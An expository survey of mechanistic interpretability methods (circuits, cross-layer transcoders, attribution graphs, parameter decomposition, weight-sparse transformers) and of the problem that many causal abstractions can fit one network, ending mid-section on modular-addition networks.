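*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines an interpretation of a model as an abstraction of one of its circuits, so an interpretation of the circuit counts as an interpretation of the whole model. A circuit only has to return the model's outputs on the task's inputs. The paper also assumes that altering parts outside the circuit doesn't change the model's interpretation. On this assumption, it makes ten variants of each of several GPT-2 and Pythia models by altering components outside their known circuits for completing names. It then compares the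 variants' activations to judge whether two models share an algorithm.

The assumption is harmless if the altered parts have no effect under any intervention that the interpretation covers. But an ablation test on ordinary inputs can't establish that. For example, setting $Y_2$ to zero changes neither of the network's answers, but it increases the number of interventions the algorithm fits from three to all four.

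### The case for interpreting circuits

There is still a good argument for interpreting the circuit rather than the whole network. A language model does many different things, and most of its parts may have nothing to do with any particular one. An account of how it completes names shouldn't change when someone alters a head that only helps to close brackets.

Circuits also give researchers a place to start. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* distinguishes a "where-then-what" strategy, which finds a circuit and then interprets it, from a "what-then-where" strategy, which starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The second strategy requires a good guess at the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* points out that researchers often have no clear way to come up with plausible algorithms for complex tasks, whereas they can search for circuits automatically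 without knowing what the circuits compute. Neither strategy guarantees a unique answer, but a search for circuits can narrow down which parts of the network to interpret.

These are reasons to look for the circuit first, but they don't justify testing the algorithm only in the circuit. Leaving the rest of the network running will change a test's result only if the rest is relevant to something the algorithm is supposed to explain.

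A defender of circuits could reply that a part's role is sometimes hard to see in the intact network. For example, the backup heads limit the loss from disabling the Name Mover Heads to 5%. Researchers can legitimately hold the backup heads fixed to avoid this problem, but an algorithm that passes such a test describes the model under that condition. A description that predicts what the model will do after losing its Name Mover Heads must also include the backup heads.

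## Transcoders, replacement models and attribution graphs

A circuit subgraph consists of the network's own heads, neurons and connections. Researchers now often look for circuits in a *replacement model* instead, a copy of the network with some parts swapped for substitutes that are easier to interpret. A circuit in the copy is only indirect evidence about the original, because the substitutes may produce the same outputs in a different way.

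Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a widely used method of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. It produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead from the words of one prompt to the model's next word. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The method has seven steps:

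| Step | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Train transcoders to imitate the MLPs | Builds substitutes |
| Swap them in for the MLPs | Substitutes |
| Fix attention and normalisation at their values on one prompt | Substitutes constants for computations |
| Add error nodes | Substitutes again, with constants that cancel the transcoders' errors |
| Draw the graph | Decomposes the input to each feature into a sum |
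| Prune the graph | Omits small contributions |
| Group features into supernodes | Merges variables, which may or may not give an abstraction |

None of these steps simply recodes the network's variables. Sparse autoencoders, the forerunners of transcoders, come closer to doing that.

### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

Single neurons are hard to interpret. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. Researchers therefore look for features that each have a single meaning.

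A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a long list of feature activations, nearly all zero, and to rebuild the vector from that list. If it rebuilt every vector perfectly, the list would be a translation of the vector, containing the same information. Real SAEs leave some error, so their lists are approximate translations at best.

Intervening on the features is also a problem, because they usually outnumber the dimensions of the vector. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and an SAE has three features, which point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The SAE describes the vector (0.7, 0.7) with the third feature alone, at activation 1, but setting the first two features to 0.7 and the third to 0 gives the same vector. The features are therefore not a true translation, in which different settings of the new variables would always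 correspond to different states of the network.

Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that we can tolerate many flaws in a method that only models what activations represent. The network's computation may be hard to follow in terms of SAE features, but the features still describe activations that the network itself computed.

A *transcoder* takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it models a computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky et al., 2024) introduced transcoders to circuit analysis, using language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Their main advantage is that they bypass the MLP's non-linear function, which makes it hard to calculate one feature's effect on a later one. Olah now thinks researchers underappreciated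 how radical the move to transcoders was. A transcoder can have small errors and features with clear meanings, and still compute its output differently from the MLP.

Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions plus a penalty on active features.

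The largest transcoder for the research model has 10 million features, and the largest for Haiku has 30 million. The research model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so its transcoder has nearly 600,000 features per layer. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. This step therefore doesn't coarsen the network. It does shorten the description of each prompt, since only 88 of the research model's features are active on an average token, but it does so by using more features, each of them more specific.

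The transcoder's features have their own weights, learned when the transcoder is trained, and a feature need not correspond to any set of neurons in the original network. The step therefore doesn't decompose the MLP either.

### How often the replacement agrees with the original

In the second step, the transcoder's predictions replace every MLP's output. The replacement model built from the research model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

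The transcoder's average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%. But when the transcoder replaces all the MLPs, errors in earlier layers alter the input to later ones, and it was not trained on such input. Small errors at each layer can therefore add up and change the model's answer.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports much better agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whose replacement matched it on 98.7% of tokens. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models, transcoders and prompts differ. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to check fidelity on the model and task they want to study, partly because most tests have used short texts like those in the transcoder's training data.

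*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* concludes from its high figure that poor transcoders aren't the reason it found no circuits of a certain type in the smallest model. The figure makes poor transcoders a less likely explanation but can't rule them out. A replacement model can choose the same token as the original for different reasons, and it may lack a circuit that the original has.

### Matching one prompt exactly

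Agreement on half of the prompts is too low for studying the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original model on that prompt and record its attention patterns (the weights each head gives to each token) and the factors by which normalisation rescales the residual stream. The local replacement model uses these recorded values as constants.

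With these constants in place, one feature affects the input of a later one linearly, but the graph can no longer show why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that a head attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right date.

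The researchers then add *error nodes*, one for each token and layer. Each error node is the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's prediction. If one entry of the real output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the error node adds 0.8.

After this correction, every activation and output of the local replacement model matches the original exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that they match because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoders fail to capture. A transcoder that always predicted 0 would match just as well, with an error node of 5, so the exact match is no evidence that the features explain anything.

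A better measure is how much of the graph depends on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, both of which would be 1 if there were no errors. The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more influential nodes counting for more. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that we can trace back to the words of the prompt. Suppose the prompt affects one feature, which affects the output, and error nodes supply 20% of the input at each step. Completeness is then 0.80, and the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

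One of their example graphs shows why the research model continues "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". It has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness on the same prompt was 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Cross-layer transcoders also scored better on average over the researchers' test prompts. On some prompts, though, error nodes hide almost everything. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and misspellings, almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what had led Haiku to refuse.

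### Drawing and pruning the graph

The graph has nodes for the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of all the linear paths between them. If the source has an activation of 2 and the strength is 0.5, the edge contributes 1 to the feature's input. The edges into a feature add up to its whole input, and the feature becomes active if this sum is above its threshold.

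This decomposition is exact, but the number it decomposes comes from the local replacement model. It shows how much each source contributed on one prompt, so a different prompt needs a new graph.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the same algorithm to Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, computes edges only for the 7,500 most influential features. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs, keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, this leaves 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. A looser threshold leaves 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

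When we drop a variable to form an abstraction, we write its effect into the functions of the remaining variables. Pruning drops both the variable and its effect, so the edges into a feature no longer add up to its input. Ameisen and colleagues account for this by counting pruned nodes as errors when they score the smaller graph. But they deliberately don't score the simplified diagrams in their case studies, which often leave out necessary but uninteresting features such as "this is a math problem".

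### When a supernode is an abstraction

A pruned graph may still contain several features that do almost the same thing. In the research model, for example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. On a prompt that asks for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", only the word's first letter matters, and all three features affect the same later nodes. The researchers group such features by hand into a *supernode*.

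Ameisen and colleagues need supernodes partly because the features are too specific. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but there was none. The features also seemed to become more specific as the transcoder got larger. The researchers describe this as a problem of features being at the wrong level of abstraction.

Grouping features into a supernode resembles merging variables, which gives an abstraction only if the merged variable has definite effects. Suppose a supernode contains two features. Each unit of the first adds 1 to the score for some word, and each unit of the second adds 3. If we describe the supernode by its total activation, a total of 2 could raise the score by 2 or by 6, depending on which feature is active. Setting the total to 2 therefore has no definite effect, just as raising total cholesterol has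 none.

Ameisen and colleagues look for features whose effects on later nodes have the same sign. Matching signs aren't enough here, since 2 and 6 are both positive. A weighted total that counts the second feature three times would help only if the features affect every other node in the same proportion.

The usual test of a supernode multiplies every feature in it by the same number. This keeps the features' proportions fixed, so the test never compares two settings with the same total but different active features. A supernode that passes can therefore be a good summary for interventions that scale the whole group, but not for interventions that change which members are active.

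*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes forming supernodes automatically. This would save work and make groupings easier to repeat, but researchers would still have to check that interventions on the groups have the effects the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has just memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

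In the simplified graph, a "Dallas" supernode activates "Texas", which activates "say Austin". Separately, "capital" activates "say a capital", which also activates "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut past the two-step route from "Dallas" to "say Austin". We can write the two-step route as a small algorithm that finds the state $S$ containing the city, then returns the capital of $S$.

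The researchers checked the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. When they inhibited "Dallas", the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" fell, while "say a capital" hardly changed. The model then named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

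For the most informative test, the researchers first ran a version of the prompt about Oakland and found a "California" supernode where "Texas" had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", as the algorithm predicts when we set $S$ to California.

This is good evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state on this prompt. The experiment is close to an interchange intervention, except that the researchers inhibited features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal activations, and these features are never negative in ordinary use. When they replaced Texas with places that aren't US states, they also sometimes had to make the new features much stronger to change the answer. Activations like these may not correspond to any setting of $S$.

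The evidence also comes from only a handful of swaps. To show that the algorithm is a good approximate abstraction of Haiku, we would need to measure its interchange intervention accuracy over many pairs of cities. That accuracy might be well below 1, because the shortcut from "Dallas" still directly raises the probability of "Austin" after Texas is swapped for California.

### How well interventions carry over

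Case studies like this one could succeed by luck, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the activations of later features changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. A rank correlation doesn't test whether the sizes of the effects are right.

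Part of this agreement may result from how the interventions are done. The researchers usually hold MLP outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer, so that an intervention has no indirect effects before that point. Within this range, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost guaranteed to match the graph. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, a drop in B after inhibiting A is expected, and the real test is whether C changes too. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. They also fixed their supernodes before measuring any effects, which makes the results more convincing.

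In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, where 0 means a perfect match. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect this is because the replacement model keeps normalisation fixed, while the original model rescales its activations after the change.

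Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often, but they predicted the direction of these effects slightly less accurately and their size clearly less accurately. So for this method, a replacement that predicts outputs better isn't necessarily a better guide to interventions.

The developers are fairly modest about what the graphs show. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took. Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a source of hypotheses about the original model and test them by intervening on it. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as successes, which prove that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of what the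 model was doing.

### The same outputs by another route

Olah built a simple example of a transcoder that gets the right outputs by the wrong mechanism. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. On ordinary data, the transcoder learns the same solution.

Olah then made a list that begins 1, 1, 1 and has zeros everywhere else much more common than any other input. The faithful solution needs three active features for this input, one for each 1. The transcoder instead developed a single feature that recognises the whole list and produces all three 1s, although the original network processes this list the same way as any other. The penalty on active features rewards this sort of memorisation.

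We can see the difference by changing the input slightly. Suppose the memorising feature is

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

and adds $f$ to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input, $f$ is 1 and all three outputs are right. If we raise $x_1$ to 1.1, the original network returns 1.1, 1, 1. The feature also rises to 1.1, so on its own it would give 1.1, 1.1, 1.1.

Olah's proposed remedy, *Jacobian matching*, uses this difference. During training, it penalises the transcoder when its outputs respond to small input changes differently from the original's. This removed the memorising feature in the toy example. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs how outputs respond to inputs.

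A transcoder that imitates one MLP at a time has limited room to go wrong, because it has to reproduce the original's state after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder has more, because a feature in an early layer can supply the output of a later one directly. The small network that compares two pairs of bits shows how. On the input 10, 00, its neurons $L_1$, $M_1$ and $M_3$ all have an activation of 1, and $M_1$ and $M_3$ depend on $L_1$. Now imagine a substitute with the feature

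$$F = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - c - d)$$

which is 1 on this input and 0 on the other fifteen. If $F$ writes 1 to $L_1$, $M_1$ and $M_3$, this one feature reproduces every hidden activation. Twelve features of this kind, one for each input that activates any hidden neuron, do the same for the whole network.

The substitute matches the original exactly on all 16 inputs, but it has lost the connection between the two layers. If we set $L_1$ to zero in the original, $M_1$ and $M_3$ also become zero and the answer changes to "agree". In the substitute, $F$ still supplies $M_1$ and $M_3$, so the answer stays "disagree". A penalty on active features favours the substitute because it needs only one active feature at a time, while a faithful imitation would need at least one in each layer.

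*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that training can lead cross-layer transcoders to misrepresent how a model computes its output. In a toy model that computes a logical formula in several steps, the transcoders replaced those steps with a sum of one-step routes. The replacement matched the model's behaviour, but the attribution graph did not show the steps the model had used.

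Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed the risk. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in the first layer. Collapsing the path makes the graph easier to read, and may be harmless if the later layers only amplify the same signal. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

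### Splitting up the weights

*Parameter decomposition* methods divide up the network's own weights instead of training substitutes for its MLPs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) argues that transcoders have a different mathematical form from the layers they imitate, so it is hard to relate a transcoder's features to the weights of those layers. This makes it difficult to predict the effects of editing those weights.

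The basic idea is to write each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (2, 0), the whole matrix gives (6, 0). The first part alone gives the same result, so we can ablate the second on this input without changing the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) develops the approach further. In its terms, each part reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output.

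A useful decomposition must do more than add up to the original weights. Two copies of the weight matrix, each scaled by one half, also add up to it, but the network would need both on every input. The methods therefore look for simple parts, only a few of which matter on any given input. It must also be possible to ablate the rest in any combination without much effect on the output. Otherwise, two parts that contribute +10 and −10 to an output would seem unnecessary because ablating both changes nothing, even though ablating either one alone has a large effect.

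The methods differ in how they find the parts that matter. *Stochastic parameter decomposition* (2025), the successor to *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, was easier to scale and tested random combinations of full and partial ablations. Random tests can miss rare failures. For example, if the output changes only when ten particular parts are missing together, and each test removes each part independently with probability one half, only about one test in a thousand will reveal the change. Bushnaq and colleagues' *adversarial parameter decomposition* instead searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

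They applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The resulting parts were about as interpretable as transcoder features and less prone to splitting one feature into many specific ones. To test their understanding, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words for emotions, and the change was predictable.

The decomposition isn't perfect, so each matrix has an extra term that holds whatever the other parts leave out. This term resembles an error node, but it consists of weights that stay the same on every prompt, rather than a correction recalculated for each one.

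These parts are better candidates than transcoder features for components of the network in Craver's sense, because they make up its weights and ablation shows whether they matter on a given input. But they don't fit neatly at a level below the attention heads, because in the attention layers they typically span several heads. A head and a weight component can therefore overlap without either containing the other.

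### Training a network that is easier to take apart

Another option is to train a new network whose parts are easier to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, and the network is less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

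For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, the researchers looked for the smallest set of nodes (the circuit) that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit, with only 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. An early MLP has one neuron that is active on any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Describing these parts nearly describes the algorithm, as it does for the vision circuits that gave the field its name.

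A second circuit distinguishes flat lists from nested ones by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A description that only matched the model's usual outputs would have given no reason to expect the mistake.

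*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable role on their own, which isn't true of ordinary models. But sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models.

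To explain existing models, they train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and add *bridges*, small maps that convert the activations of one into those of the other at each layer. They also run hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and train the sparse model so that these hybrids predict nearly the same outputs as the ordinary model. This makes the sparse model a substitute for the ordinary one, like a transcoder. The hybrids test the substitute more strictly than comparing final outputs does, but we still need to test a circuit in the sparse model with a matching intervention in the ordinary one before we can say that both work the same way.

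## Several high-level algorithms for one network

Several different algorithms can each pass every intervention test on the same network. Sometimes they all pass because each describes a different aspect of the same computation. Other times they contradict each other, so at most one can correctly describe how the network reaches its answers.

### A counter with two unranked abstractions

A counter runs from 0 to 5 and then starts again, moving one step at each tick. One coarser model of it records only whether the number is even or odd. Another records only the remainder after dividing the number by 3.

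| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd |
| Remainder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both models are exact abstractions of the counter. Setting the counter to 2 or to 4 translates to "set the parity to even", and in either case the number is odd after the next tick. Setting it to 1 or to 4 translates to "set the remainder to 1", and in either case the next remainder is 2. A model that records only whether the number is below 3 is not an exact abstraction, because 1 and 2 are both below 3, but after one tick 1 becomes 2, which is still below 3, and 2 becomes 3, which is not.

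We can't work out the remainder from the parity, since 0 and 2 are both even but leave different remainders. Nor can we work out the parity from the remainder, since 0 and 3 leave the same remainder but have different parities. No other map would work if we use the same one at every tick, because after three ticks the remainder is back at its starting value but the parity has flipped.

Mathematicians call an ordering of this kind a *partial order*. For finite systems, a constructive abstraction of a constructive abstraction is also a constructive abstraction of the original system. If two models are abstractions of each other, they differ only by a one-to-one recoding, so we can treat them as one. But in some pairs, neither model is an abstraction of the other. The abstractions of this counter form a diamond, with the full counter at the bottom, parity and remainder side by side in the middle,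 and a model with a single state at the top. Parity and remainder together determine the number. For example, an odd number with remainder 2 must be 5.

The abstractions of some systems do form a single sequence, from finest to coarsest. A coarser version of a counter is itself a counter, and its length must divide the length of the original. A counter that cycles through eight numbers can therefore be coarsened only to four, two or one, and each of these is an abstraction of the one before. A counter with six numbers can be coarsened to three or two, but neither of these is an abstraction of the other, because 2 does not divide 3.

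The most detailed abstraction of a network is the network itself. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that the list of a network's inputs and outputs is also an abstraction, with two variables. Every algorithm that gets the right answers lies between these two extremes, so any two of them share a finer description and a coarser one. Sharing these descriptions doesn't show whether the two algorithms agree about the intermediate steps.

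### When two algorithms conflict

Two algorithms conflict if they predict different results for the same intervention on the network. The two algorithms for the small maximum-finding network conflict because they predict different outputs after one swap of its hidden neurons. Parity and remainder never conflict, because they are different properties of the same number.

If two algorithms both match the network exactly on some intervention, they predict the same result for it. They can conflict only over interventions where at least one of them hasn't been shown to match the network, or over a further claim, such as that the network "really" computes one of them.

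*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* uses a broader definition, counting two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if the same strategy produced both but they give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Taken literally, this makes an algorithm that checks two pairs of bits incompatible with a shorter version that has a variable only for the left pair, although the second is an abstraction of the first.

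*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* instead treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In it, Sun and Toneva test a measure of this on six hand-written ways to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They built 100 networks for each and compared the networks' hidden activations. On a scale where 1 means the comparison can't distinguish two interpretations, the sorting methods scored 0.43 with each other on average, but only 0.01 with the counting methods. This suggests that algorithms can disagree to different degrees. For example, sorting upwards and sorting downwards are different procedures that share the coarser description "sort, then compare".

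### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The main experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* use networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are equal.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subgraph as its own network and found 85 perfect circuits, which made no errors. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, using a threshold to decide which activations count as 0 and which as 1. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent labellings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

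They also started from two formulas for XOR and searched the network for neurons that could represent the intermediate values with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. Even with only two formulas, they found 159 perfect minimal mappings. Both formulas had such mappings, so the test did not identify a unique algorithm or a unique location for it.

These numbers overstate how many true rivals there are, as we can see from another XOR network that the paper describes in detail. One of its circuits has 24 interpretations. The published thresholds show that each hidden neuron in this circuit has three ranges of activation, one for when both inputs are 0, one for when both are 1 and one for when they differ. A logic gate has only two values, so every label has to merge two of the ranges. For one neuron in the first hidden layer, the choices are:

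| Inputs | Activation | Threshold at −0.003 | Threshold at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| Different | in between | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower threshold the neuron means "not both inputs are 1", and with the higher one it means "neither input is 1". Each meaning is a coarsening of the same three-valued variable, and neither can be derived from the other, as with parity and remainder. Someone who kept all three values would not have to choose between them.

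The 24 interpretations use only six combinations of thresholds. Each combination appears four times, with gates that differ only in cases that never arise on ordinary inputs. For example, a neuron in the second layer can be labeled as computing "A or B" from two earlier neurons, or as just copying A. These labels disagree only when A is 0 and B is 1, which can't happen on ordinary inputs because A means "not both inputs are 1" and B means "neither input is 1". But an interchange intervention could produce this case by taking A's value from one input pair and B's from another, and then only one of the labels could be right.

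The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they have passed an interchange test. But that test changes one variable at a time and compares only the final output, so changing several together might eliminate some of them.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search only covered circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

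Training on several tasks had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell significantly as a network had to compute more logic gates at once, up to four, probably because it had fewer neurons to spare for each gate. Large language models have far more neurons than these networks but also far more tasks, so we can't predict from these two results how many explanations a language model would have.

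To test a larger network, the researchers trained one to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST. It has two layers of 128 neurons, but they searched only its last part, which narrows to three neurons per layer. That part had 3,209 perfect circuits. They reason that any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. The problem therefore also occurs in a network trained on images, though the part they searched is as small as the XOR network. They accept that larger models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

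### Why any network can match any algorithm

The XOR experiments assign each variable to particular neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if we may first recode a layer's activations with any one-to-one map, however complicated. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

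- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different activations to different inputs.
- Each layer has activations that would lead to any given output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gets the task right.

The theorem covers the interventions normally tested, whose values come from other inputs or from earlier interventions of the same kind. Its assumptions are fairly mild. For instance, the researchers show that an untrained transformer almost certainly satisfies the second assumption if it computes with exact real numbers.

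A small example shows how such a match arises. Suppose a network receives a number from 0 to 3 and reports whether it is odd. Our far-fetched algorithm first computes L, whether the number is large (2 or 3). It then answers "odd" if either L is true or the number is 1 or 2, but not both. This gives the right answer for all four numbers. If the network uses this algorithm, reversing L will also reverse its answer.

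To make the network match the algorithm, we map each hidden activation vector to a code consisting of the value of L and a label that identifies the input. If we run the network on 0 and replace L with its value on 2, we get the code "large, input 0", which no input produces. The map has to translate this code back into an activation vector, but nothing determines which one, so we can pick an unused vector that makes the network output "odd", as the algorithm predicts. We can do the same for all the other swaps. The map is then a lookup table that supplies the link between size and output that the network lacks.

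### Perfect scores on untrained models

A theorem of this kind wouldn't matter much if nobody could find the maps in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, from single neurons to rotations to reversible neural networks.

In one experiment, a small network determined whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the fit to an algorithm that checks each pair for equality fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show that the network had finished using those checks by then. With the non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so there was no longer a drop to support that conclusion. The most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% even on networks with random weights, in the best of five runs.

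The second experiment used prompts that require a name, like the one about Anna and Tom. The algorithm's one variable represents whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Pythia language models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned this task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them. The fit was perfect for untrained models of every size, up to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, which violates the theorem's last assumption, so the map itself must have done part of the computation.

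The untrained models' IIA fell from perfect to low when the names in the test differed from those used to fit the map. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and the researchers describe that map as an extreme form of overfitting. In the equality experiment, they also failed to fit an algorithm that copies the first vector and computes the answer from it. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every type of map, which they attribute to their reversible networks being too small.

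### Control without a good explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still regard abstraction-under-translation as a reasonable account of what it takes to implement a computation. Their circuit that computes its final answer from all four bits at once also checks the first pair, but that check plays no part in the output. Their account commits them to counting the check, after recoding, as a step in the three-gate algorithm.

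Suppose the bits are 11 and 01, so the first pair matches, the second doesn't, and the answer is "disagree". Reversing the circuit's first check doesn't change the answer, but reversing the recoded step, which also means rewriting the rule for the answer, changes the answer to "agree", as the algorithm predicts. The rewritten rule causes this change, and the original check still has no effect on the answer.

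Geiger, Harding and Icard think that people who deny that this circuit implements the algorithm are really objecting to it as an *explanation*. They think the control that the recoding gives us would be enough if we only wanted to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But researchers usually also care about untried inputs and the effects of further training, and they often have only a vague idea of a task's boundaries. For these purposes, Geiger, Harding and Icard expect explanations to be more useful when their variables are native to how the system works.

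This reply is sensible, but if we accept it, saying that a network implements an algorithm under an unrestricted map tells us almost nothing, and evidence that the algorithm will predict new behaviour has to come from elsewhere. They also write that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required operations in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. This fits the results only for the algorithm that copies the first vector, because the same kind of map matched the other two algorithms in the equality experiment almost perfectly.

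### Clocks and pizzas

Some of the clearest disputes about which algorithm a network really uses involve networks that do arithmetic. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Networks trained on this task often represent the numbers as points around a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) compares two ways a network can use this circle to add.

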